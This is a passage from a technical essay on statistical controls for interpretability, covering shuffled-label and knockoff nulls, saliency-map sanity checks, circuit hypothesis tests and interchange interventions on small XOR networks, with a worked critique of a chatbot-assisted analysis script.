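| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
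| 2 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| 4 | 210 | 4 | 840 |
| 6 | 210 | 8 | 1,680 |
| 8 | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

Pure noise also gives a peak at medium orders, mainly because there are more sets of that size, so a peak there is no sign of structure. An untrained network's peak could be elsewhere because its outputs are not independent. The change during training is much better evidence that the network learned something.

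The table also shows why high-order interactions are fragile. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), another paper from the group, reports that a little noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially the high-order ones. With ten features, independent noise in the outputs becomes 32 times as large in the order-ten interaction. To correct for this, the group learns a small noise term and removes it while searching for the sparsest interactions. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes the same step. A control would have to repeat it too.

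These findings don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that untrained ReLU networks compute simple functions, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose an untrained network gives every masked version of an input a probability between 0.51 and 0.52 of being a dog. A Boolean rule for this network would be "always dog", which is as short as a rule can be. Ren and colleagues, however, count an interaction as salient if its strength exceeds 3% of the average difference between the outputs for the full and fully masked inputs, and they rescale the strengths at each stage of training. Small differences between the outputs can therefore appear as many complex interactions.

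Researchers can also repeat rule extraction on untrained networks, but the results may not follow the pattern seen with interactions, which become simpler early in training. Extracted rules may instead become longer if the untrained network gives the same answer to every input. A researcher therefore has to measure the expected null with the same extraction algorithm rather than take it from a study of interactions.

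### Interactions tested against knockoffs

Knockoff features, the artificial partners described earlier, put the control inside a single network. *DeepPINK* (2018) uses them to select features in deep networks while controlling the false discovery rate,

FDR = expected value of (irrelevant features selected / all features selected),

where the ratio counts as zero if nothing is selected. A feature is irrelevant if it tells us nothing more about the label once we know the other features.

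The standard procedure, which comes from Barber and Candès, gives each feature a score W, its importance in the trained network minus the importance of its knockoff. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it by the same amount. The number of features that lose by at least *t* therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones win by at least *t*. To keep the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level *q*, we use the smallest *t* for which

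(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and select every feature with W ≥ t.

This makes knockoffs less useful for short rules. Even if no knockoff does well, the top of the fraction is 1, so the procedure must select either no features or at least ten at q = 0.1 and at least five at q = 0.2. If only the three features in the rule "(A and B) or (not C)" mattered, the procedure would usually select nothing, however strong the evidence. Shuffled labels are a better control for rules with only a few conditions, while knockoffs are better suited to large rule sets, such as the thousands of rules that Benamira and colleagues extracted from a genetic dataset.

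*DeepROCK* (2023) extends error control from single features to interactions between features in deep networks. Counting errors is harder for pairs, because either member may be irrelevant. If feature A matters and B doesn't, the network is as likely to appear to combine A with B's knockoff as with B itself. If neither feature matters, four versions of the pair are equally likely: one with both real features, two with a real feature and a knockoff, and one with both knockoffs. We can therefore estimate how many pairs of real features are false by subtracting the number of pairs with two knockoffs from the number of mixed pairs. For example, if the 50 strongest pairs include 40 real pairs, 8 mixed pairs and 2 pairs with two knockoffs, about 8 − 2 = 6 of the 40 real pairs are false, or 15%.

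This estimate misses another kind of error. A and B may be two symptoms that separately raise the risk of a disease, each by a fixed amount. Neither knockoff has any link to the disease of its own, so pairs that include one will tend to look weaker than the real pair. If the measure of interaction also rises with the importance of the individual features, A and B will seem to interact when they don't. Ojala and Garriga's permutation within each class is a better test of the combination, because it preserves each symptom's own link to the disease. For an extracted term such as "A and B", knockoffs can help show that both features belong in the rules, and the permutation can show whether joining them with AND adds anything beyond their separate effects.

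## When does a random-data control give the wrong verdict?

A random-data control gives *false reassurance* when rules pass even though the claim about them is false, and a *false alarm* when rules fail even though the network has learned them. Many of these errors come from a badly chosen null, which either lacks more than the structure under test or still contains some of that structure.

### False reassurance

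Shuffling the labels removes every link between inputs and labels, so a rule set can pass the control even if only one of its features is really related to the label. A conditional randomisation test avoids this by examining one feature at a time. To test fever, we keep the labels and all the other symptoms, and give each patient a new random value for fever. The chance of a "yes" is the share of patients with the same other symptoms who have a fever. We then retrain, extract and compare as usual. If fever matters only because it often accompanies a rash, the new values accompany a rash just as often, and the rules stay as accurate as before. If the real rules are more accurate than nearly all the null ones, fever adds information about the label that the other symptoms don't provide.

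Repeating this for every feature takes a lot of computation. *Conditional Randomization Rank Test* (2021) proposes a faster version and compares it with two other fast methods on simulated data, with 400 observations of 101 variables. In one simulation, the variable under test affected the outcome only in combination with the other 100. The paper reports that only its test stayed both fast and sensitive in complicated settings like this one. This is encouraging for testing rules, whose conditions often matter only in combination.

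Null networks that train badly are also too easy to beat. If they stop training before they have fitted the shuffled labels, they may give every patient the same answer. If exactly half of the 200 test patients are ill, every null run then scores 50%. Real rules that score 51% beat all 99 null runs, giving p = 0.01, although they are right for only two more patients than guessing would be on average. Networks that memorised the shuffled labels would produce different rules each time, with scores spread several points either side of 50%. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem by training until the networks fit nearly all the shuffled labels. Reports of a control should include how well the null networks fit their own labels.

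Each null run should repeat any tuning, but people often tune without noticing it. An analyst may try several ways of coding age, drop a clinic with messy records and settle on a network size, all while watching the results on the real labels. Suppose the data contain no pattern and the analyst scores 20 independent attempts on the 200 test patients. The best attempt will average about 56.6% accuracy, and only about 3% of null runs with a single attempt will do as well. A program can't repeat the analyst's judgement on every null run as it can an automatic search, so it is safer to make such choices on half of the records and run the control on the other half.

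A lucky training run has the same effect as a lucky setting. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) runs AI data-analysis agents many times on both real data and noise. It checks whether the average answer on the real data supports the research question and whether the answers differ from those on noise. Extracted rules need the same repetition. An analyst could train 20 networks on the real labels and use their median accuracy, as long as they also train 20 networks on each shuffled dataset.

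More runs don't help if the real inputs contain a confounder, something linked to both the inputs and the labels. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are on a ward where 80% have the disease, and 20% of the other patients have it. Every patient on that ward gets a blood test that no other ward uses. The rule "ill if the record contains this test" is right for 80% of patients, compared with about 50% for rules from shuffled labels, so it easily passes the control. The network did learn this rule, and it will work on new patients at the same hospital. But the rule doesn't describe the biology of the disease, and at a hospital that gives everyone the test, it would classify every patient as ill.

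The remedy, as in the mushroom control, is to shuffle the labels only within groups, here among patients on the same ward. The null networks can then learn the ward rule too, so the real rules pass only if they predict better than the ward alone. If nobody recorded the ward, the rules need testing at another hospital.

### A null that leaks

"Random" data can still contain a pattern, which may cause a false alarm. In *A very long chat (and Python code writing) with Anthropic's Claude*, Schulman had the chatbot write a script that trains a small network on a function, such as the square root, and then analyses the network. The published transcript is informal, covers only a few runs, and tests weight sensitivity and SHAP values instead of rules, but it has enough detail to work out what went wrong with one of the random-data controls.

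The network has one input, ReLU layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, and one output. The square-root data were 198 values of x from 1 to 99.5, and the script kept some of them for testing. Weight sensitivity is the change in the output when the script adds small random numbers to the weights of one layer. SHAP is a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs.

At first, the script analysed a network only if its R² on the test data, the share of the variation in the outputs that its predictions explain, was at least 0.95. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give a negative one. When Schulman used random outputs, y = rand(), R² was 0.16 and the script stopped. Claude called this "a good sanity check". It showed that the network had not found a pattern in noise, but it didn't test the analysis, which the script never ran on random data. Any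 control with such a cut-off can give false reassurance, because it discards the results on random data before anyone sees them.

Schulman also tried y = x · rand(), where rand() is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each x. R² was 0.35, so the script stopped again. He then disabled the cut-off and reran the same data, which gave an R² of 0.49. He showed Claude the resulting analysis without naming the function. Every layer became more sensitive as x increased, and Claude suggested, with a plausible explanation, that the function might be 1/x.

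This null contains a real pattern, since rand() averages 0.5 and y therefore averages x/2. The best possible prediction is x/2, which explains a variance of Var(x)/4. For any given x, the remaining variance is x²/12, because a random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The highest R² that any model can expect is therefore

R² = (Var(x)/4) / (Var(x)/4 + E[x²]/12),

where E[x²] is the average of x².

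If x is uniform between 1 and 99.5, its variance is 98.5²/12 ≈ 808.5 and its mean is 50.25, so E[x²] ≈ 808.5 + 50.25² ≈ 3,334. The ceiling is 202.1 / (202.1 + 277.8) ≈ 0.42. The score of 0.49 is higher because the ceiling applies to unlimited test data, and a score on a small test set can exceed it by chance. The training losses suggest that the networks had learned nearly everything there was to learn. Predicting x/2 leaves an average squared error of about 278, and the last training losses in the transcript are 247 and 282.

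Rules extracted from these networks could look like discoveries. For example, the rule "y is above its median if x is above its median" would be right about 74% of the time. A genuine rule with 70% accuracy would therefore fail a test against this null.

Shuffling the real outputs would have avoided the leak, because it would have kept the 198 square roots and their range but removed their link to x. A quick way to check any such control is to fit a straight line to part of the data and test it on the rest. R² on the rest should be about zero or below, though this check can miss a curved pattern.

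A more careful null can also preserve structure. For instance, swap randomisation keeps the number of symptoms each patient has. If the labels stay with the patients and the real rule is "ill if at least five of the nine recorded symptoms are present", every null dataset contains the same rule. The real rule will therefore fail the test, but this shows only that it depends on how many symptoms a patient has, not on which ones.

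Schulman next used y = rand() with the same values of x as for the square root. The table compares the sensitivity of layer 1 across the transcript's runs. The script numbers layers from 0, so layer 1 refers to the weights between the first and second hidden layers.

| Function | R² | Small x | Medium x | Large x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.98 | 1.19 | 2.57 | 3.50 |
| Square root | 0.99 | 3.42 | 7.97 | 12.42 |
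| Square root | 0.99 | 6.40 | 16.34 | 30.02 |
| Square root | 0.97 | 1.32 | 4.63 | 10.41 |
| x · rand() | 0.49 | 0.76 | 2.81 | 5.06 |
| rand() | −0.23 | 3.13 | 7.53 | 10.74 |
| rand() | −0.13 | 0.80 | 1.75 | 2.87 |

Sensitivity rises with x in every row, including those for pure noise. Claude had earlier explained the rise as layer 1 doing the "heavy lifting" for large numbers. A simpler explanation is that a small change to a weight changes the next unit's sum by that amount times the activation the weight multiplies, and activations in a ReLU network tend to grow with the input. The networks trained on noise had learned little more than the average, since their final training losses were about 0.09, close to the 0.083 that always predicting 0.5 would give. So the random-data control gave the right verdict here, that the rising pattern is no evidence that the network learned square roots.

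In the transcript's final comparison, Claude contrasts the last square-root run (10.41 for large x) with the last noise run (2.87) and concludes that the size of the sensitivity reflects learning. There are too few runs to support that conclusion, and the other noise run reached 10.74, while the first square-root run reached only 3.50.

The SHAP values separated the two functions better. They averaged between 1.05 and 3.33 for the square root and between 0.007 and 0.075 for rand(). Part of this gap comes from the scale of the data, because the square roots range from 1 to 10 and vary about eight times as much as random numbers from 0 to 1. With only one input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, so it is near zero for any network that gives almost the same output for every x. The values for x · rand() were 20.6 and 13.8, far higher than for the square root, because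 its outputs go up to almost 100. SHAP values can be compared only if the random-data control has the same output scale as the real data.

### What networks learn from random labels

Networks trained on random labels still learn about their inputs, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says they "should not learn anything meaningful". They can't learn a general link between inputs and labels, since there is none. But in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that this training aligns the first layer's weights with the principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs centred on zero and initial weights that favour no direction.

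Symmetry in the data can make weights trained on random labels line up with the data's axes. Suppose each patient has two measurements, and a plot of them forms a long, tilted oval that looks the same when reflected across its long axis. Random labels are unrelated to a patient's position, so they favor neither side, and the initial weights are as likely as their mirror images. Every training run therefore has an equally likely mirror-image run that ends with mirror-image weights. Over many runs, the weights must form a cloud with the same symmetry as the oval, so the axes of the two line up. Real labels could break the symmetry, for example if illness were more common on one side.

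The proof doesn't determine how far the weights spread along each axis. In the experiments, the spread first increased and then decreased as the variance of the inputs grew. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without a formal argument, that gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance but compensates when the directions with the most variance start to dominate the others.

They also found the alignment in networks trained on photographs, with both random and real labels. They then trained networks on 20,000 randomly labelled photographs, followed by 25,000 others with new labels. Training on the first set often made training on the second faster, even when they rescaled the weights to their original size in between. In one small network, drawing random first-layer weights with the same covariances as the learned ones reproduced almost all of the advantage. In another, they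 set the weights of three layers using only the statistics of the images. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights.

With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the first stage slowed the second instead of giving it a head start, probably because units in later layers had specialised and responded to few new images. But the head start is consistent with the 2026 study of ReLU networks described earlier, in which activation patterns still carried information about the true classes after training on permuted labels.

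A shuffled-label control can cause a false alarm if the extraction algorithm uses the true labels. Suppose a disease is common in adults and rare in children, and the measurements that vary most are those that change with age. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses may still contain units that separate adults from children. If the algorithm groups patients by their true diagnosis and looks for units that are active in each group, it could find those units and return the rule "ill if adult". The null rules would then be nearly as accurate as the real ones. To prevent this, every step of a null run has to use the shuffled labels, including any grouping or refitting during extraction.

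### Random weights and too few runs

Random weights can also produce useful hidden units before any training. Of the random two-input units described earlier, about 3.5% compute "A and not B" and another 3.5% compute "B and not A". A hidden layer of 100 random units contains at least one of each about 95% of the time. XOR is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", so a decision tree that predicts the true labels from the hidden layer can recover XOR from an untrained network. The untrained recurrent networks in Tiňo and colleagues' laser experiment had a similar advantage, because the extraction step used the real sequence.

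In the XOR example, a tree would do equally well on a trained network and an untrained one. This correctly shows that the hidden layer didn't need training to make XOR easy to extract. But it would be wrong to conclude that the trained network hadn't learned XOR, because only the trained network's answers follow it. A control that tests whether a network has learned a rule should therefore extract rules from the network's answers, without using the true labels.

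A genuine rule can also fail the test because there are too few runs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) measures changes in the behaviour of language models over three repetitions and tests each change by flipping the signs of the results. Three results have 2³ = 8 possible sign combinations, and in two of these all the signs agree. Even if all three repetitions agree, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/8 = 0.25. Six repetitions would allow a p-value as low as 2/64 ≈ 0.03.

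Extra null runs can't make up for a small test set. Suppose the rules are right for 60% of all patients, while guessing is right for 50%. On 50 test patients, the rules must be right for at least 32 to reach a p-value below 0.05, which happens only about one time in three. On 500 patients, they would almost always reach it.

### Objections to the tests themselves

The most thorough criticism of randomisation tests concerns saliency maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared Adebayo and colleagues' test with one that blurs the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient maps when the researchers randomised the network from the output layer down, but substantially better in the blurring test. So did several versions of layer-wise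 relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test is also imperfect, because blurred images are unusual inputs.

They trace the disagreement partly to noise. Randomisation tests often compare maps by SSIM, a measure of similarity between images that includes the factor

(2c + k) / (a + b + k),

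where a and b are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, c is their covariance and k is a small constant. With a = b = 1 and k = 0.01, the factor is 0.60 if c is 0.6 but only 0.005 if c is 0. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so a method that drew random dots would get one of the best scores. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

An unstable rule extractor would have the same advantage in any control that is passed when the real and null rules differ. For example, DeepRED's rule sets varied enormously in size between data splits, so two of them might differ even if they described the same network. To allow for this, we can extract rules several times from the same trained network and check that the null rules differ from the real ones more than the real ones differ from each other.

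Binder and colleagues also show that randomising part of a network may not change it much. ResNets contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also change little. Randomising the later layers also can't restore information that the earlier layers discard, such as plain grass behind a golf ball.

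Large activations tend to keep their influence when the weights after them are randomised. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. When the large group adds a positive amount to the unit's sum, the small group adds more only about 3% of the time. Explanations therefore tend to highlight the same regions before and after randomisation. If a control randomises only the last layers before running an algorithm such as DeepRED, the real and null rules may be similar because both networks still rely on the same early units, so researchers need to compare the two networks' outputs before comparing their rules.

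Binder and colleagues suggest measuring changes only for features the network responds to, and leaving out the part of an explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that these fixes are hard to define in general or depend on the architecture. They mainly recommend using the test to determine whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' premise that an explanation should depend on the network's weights.

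*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two other repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents again. Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT checks how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random, instead of using a similarity measure. There is good reason to avoid similarity measures, since *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some of them distinguished maps that looked almost identical in Adebayo and colleagues' results.

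Averaging over samples should work for rules too, for instance by repeating Trepan's queries with different random inputs. The complexity test is riskier because untrained ReLU networks tend to yield short rules, so a long but genuine rule set could fail it.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld object to the choice of test images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the maps for a trained network and for a random network that represents the image reasonably well may both highlight the digit, which is the right answer. Their similarity then doesn't indicate a flaw in the explanation method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

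They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on intact digits. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's maps highlighted both.

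These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what the network has learned, but they rely on comparing example maps by eye. The modified test is also easier to pass. Both Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradient maps passed it, and Yona and Greenfeld concede that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

The same confounding can affect rules. If the true rule is "ill if fever", some untrained networks will compute it by chance, because random units often copy a single input. Planting a rule that random networks rarely compute makes the test fairer, because the extraction should find it in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

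*AllotNet* (2026) uses planted preferences to test an interpretable network that models moral judgements about humanitarian aid. Its pass marks were fixed before training. For example, the ranking of seven criteria recovered from the network must have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the planted ranking, and the top three criteria must be the same. The paper notes that a perfect score of "8/8" covers only the eight coded checks, and that its specification contains conclusions that none of them tests.

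## If the rules pass, does the network compute by them?

Passing a control can show that the rules result from training or hold in new data, but it does not show whether the network computes by them. The usual statistics, such as the rules' accuracy, depend only on the network's answers, and the two diagnostic networks in the first section gave the same answers by different steps.

### Two ways to compute XOR

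Two small networks compute XOR differently. Each has inputs A and B, two hidden threshold units and one output.

The *counting network* adds its inputs. One hidden unit fires when A + B is above 0.5, which means at least one input is present. The other fires when A + B is above 1.5, which means both are present. The output unit fires if at least one input is present but not both.

The *comparing network* subtracts each input from the other. One hidden unit fires when A − B is above 0.5, which means A without B, and the other fires when B − A is above 0.5, which means B without A. The output unit fires if either hidden unit fires.

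| A | B | Counting: at least one | Counting: both | Comparing: only A | Comparing: only B | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that writes out the truth table as a DNF returns "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" for both networks. This formula describes the steps of the comparing network, but no unit in the counting network computes either term. The formula that describes the counting network's steps, "(A or B) and not (A and B)", isn't a DNF, so the algorithm cannot return it, however the network computes its output.

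An explanation is *non-identifiable* if incompatible alternatives fit the available evidence equally well. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Here we can identify the network by inspecting its hidden units, but not from its truth table alone. One might therefore expect access to a network's internals to remove non-identifiability.

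### How many circuits fit?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then looked for *circuits*, subnetworks that connect inputs to the output. The network has only 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of connections to try.

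They ran each circuit on its own, without the units and connections outside it. If it still computed XOR perfectly, they went through it layer by layer and looked for a logic gate that matched each unit. A unit's activation is a number, so treating the unit as a gate requires a threshold above which the activation counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0, and more than one threshold may work. Suppose a unit's activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 0.5 the unit computes "A or B", and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "A and B".

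The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 logical readings each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues then varied the target function and the width of the hidden layers. No network had exactly one reading, and the median number per network rose from 38 with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five, even though the search skipped the denser circuits.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 readings. One first-layer unit computes "not both" in half of them and, with a higher threshold, "neither" in the other half, which is a real difference. But many of the other differences concern combinations of values that never occur. For example, if one unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", the first can't be 0 while the second is 1, so a later unit that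 computes the OR of the two gives the same values as one that copies "not both". Across the four possible inputs, the 24 readings produce only six distinct patterns of unit values.

A network can also have more than one valid explanation on tasks with more than two inputs. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, searched only its last few layers, which had three units each before the output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. However, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, with a significant decrease up to four gates. They suggest that such networks have less spare capacity, which may mean that large networks trained on demanding tasks are less ambiguous than these toy examples.

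They also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate. They give no counts, and the result doesn't cover random networks in general. But it does show that a detailed account of a network's internal logic can fit perfectly even when the network was never trained.

### Interchange interventions

Watching a unit shows which values it takes, but not whether later units use them. To find out, researchers change the unit's value and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In an *interchange intervention*, the new value comes from another input:

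1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the activation of one unit or group of units.
2. Run it on a *base* input, but replace that activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same replacement in the proposed algorithm, using the variable that the unit is supposed to represent.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Suppose the counting network has base input A = B = 0 and source input A = B = 1. The "at least one" unit is 1 on the source input. If we copy this 1 into the base run, the "both" unit remains 0, so the network outputs 1. This contradicts the claim that the "at least one" unit represents "A and not B", the first term of the extracted DNF. That term is 0 on both inputs, so if the claim were true, the output would stay at 0.

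*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the replacement. Two binary inputs give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. For this unit, "at least one" predicts the output correctly on all 16 and "A and not B" on only 10, which is evidence that the truth table couldn't supply.

The general theory is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that an intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. This standard is stricter than fidelity, which compares only the final outputs, without any interventions.

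Even perfect IIA doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In their main XOR example, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network's units with 100% IIA, including some for each algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their larger experiment had exactly one such mapping.

The detailed results are more encouraging than these counts. For one XOR network, only four of the 56 formulas the search allowed fitted. All four combine "A or B" with "A and B", or the negations of these, as the counting network does. Two of them are the same calculation with the 0s and 1s swapped, and the other two add a redundant step. Some of the remaining ambiguity is about location, because two units in the first layer both carry "A or B". The interventions therefore ruled out the comparing design for this network, but couldn't identify a single formula or set of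 units.

### Matching random networks to a chosen algorithm

A network may spread a variable over many units instead of keeping it in one. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses a reversible function, the *alignment map*, to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, then translates the result back into activations. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. In the original method, the map is linear and amounts to a rotation.

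*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations. Roughly, the network only has to preserve information about its input, and a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's computation. The map can work out from the activations which input the network received, then choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

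The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, which Sutter and colleagues tested experimentally. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver. They searched for this variable in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

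With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models had not learned the task even after full training, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

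In a smaller experiment, networks had to judge whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Untrained networks reached an IIA of over 80% with the most complicated map. However, the maps could not match every algorithm in practice. An algorithm that only copied the first vector into an internal variable stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear maps were too small.

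Sutter and colleagues agree that restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, and advise doing so where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. But they point to growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, in which case a linear map would miss a real mechanism. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers who use probes face the same difficulty, since a large probe can learn a task by itself.

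A random-network control runs the same search on untrained networks. If the search finds an equally good alignment there, as it did with the eight-layer map, a high IIA is not evidence of what training produced. A second check is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map failed to generalise and IIA was low. Neither check proves that a linear map is the right one, but they expose maps that have memorised what to output.

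Decompositional extraction methods usually restrict the map severely. Each of DeepRED's conditions, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", refers to a single unit and a fixed threshold, so the map cannot itself perform the computation credited to the network. However, a test of single units may reject a correct description if the network represents "fever" across ten units.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

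*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. Each circuit is a set of connections in a language model, and the researchers replace the signals on all other connections with neutral values, such as those from an altered prompt.

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
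- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge how much change counts, the test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing a connection from one of those.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

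| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name, as in "Juana" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits serve as a planted-rule test, and their success shows that the standards are achievable. The discovered circuits that failed may still have value. Shi and colleagues also ran a much easier test, comparing circuits with random ones from the same model, and report that the discovered circuits are far from random. Two of the discovered circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect, so some of their parts were unnecessary.

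A pass in the three strict tests means less than a pass in a shuffled-label control, where rules must outperform the shuffled-label results. The null hypothesis in the strict tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data show a fault, and a small dataset will show few faults. A researcher who reports such a pass should also report the smallest fault the test could have detected.

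The minimality test would suit extracted rules. To find out whether "B" belongs in the term "A and B", we could compare the effect of deleting B with the effect of deleting randomly added conditions. This would test the wording of the rules, though. To find out whether the network's units use B in that way, we would have to intervene inside the network.

### When more evidence separates the rivals

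*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of when extra evidence can and can't separate rival explanations. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, here U and V, both copy X, and the output is "U or V". Either unit alone would produce the right answer, which is called *overdetermination*.

The network could work through U, V, both, or neither. To test each explanation, we set the units it leaves out to 0 and compare the outputs with the original network's. "Neither" fails because the output is then always 0. The other three match the original outputs exactly.

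Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help, because it leaves a tie between U alone and V alone that no preference treating the two units alike can break. It also rules out the correct explanation, that the network uses both units.

Setting the units separately shows which explanation is right. If we set U to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is. The explanation "V alone" gives U no role, so it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. Setting V to 1 rules out "U alone" in the same way, so "both" is the only explanation left.

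An intervention can distinguish between the explanations only if they predict different outputs for it. For example, if we can only set U and V together, to the same value, the network outputs that value, as all three explanations predict (last row of the table).

| Evidence or restriction | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | U alone, V alone, both |
| Outputs only, shortest explanations preferred | U alone, V alone |
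| U and V forced separately | Both |
| U and V forced only together | U alone, V alone, both |

If one of the candidates is exactly right, more interventions can't hurt, since each one either rules out a wrong candidate or leaves the set unchanged. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and removing an important component may have no effect because others compensate.

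Narrowing the class of explanations works better for rules that fit the data only because the data are limited. Suppose no patient in the training records has symptom B without symptom A. "Ill if A" and "ill if A or B" then fit equally well, and a limit of one condition per rule set selects "ill if A". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents such limits as the main remedy for this kind of ambiguity, and better interventions as the main remedy for overdetermination. But a limit selects a rule by assumption, which could be tested directly by running the network on a patient who has only B.

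### Further checks on extracted rules

The most direct test of the mechanism claim is to intervene inside the network, which requires rules that describe its internal units. DeepRED's intermediate rules do, so we can swap a unit's activation between two patients and check whether the network's diagnosis changes as the rules predict. Trepan's rules refer only to inputs. We can change a patient's symptoms to test whether these rules give the same answers as the network, but both XOR networks would pass that test. To claim that the network computes by Trepan's rules, we must first propose which units represent each condition.

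Agreement across training seeds shows whether a result depends on the random initial weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how explanations vary with seeds, datasets and saved stages of training. But agreement between the rules isn't enough to show that the networks compute by them. Suppose 20 XOR networks all yield the same DNF, but interchange interventions show that 14 use the counting design and six use the comparing design. The rules would be stable but would describe the mechanism of only six networks. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two networks may have learned different things, and each set of rules may be right about its own network. Repeating the extraction on each network helps rule out an unstable extraction algorithm as the cause.

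*Fidelity on shifted inputs* measures how well the rules match the network on inputs unlike those they were fitted to. It can reveal failures that don't show up on ordinary test data, as it did for Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers. It can also distinguish networks with the same truth table. For example, if A and B are both 0.6, the counting network's sum is 1.2 and it outputs 1, while the comparing network's difference is 0 and it outputs 0.

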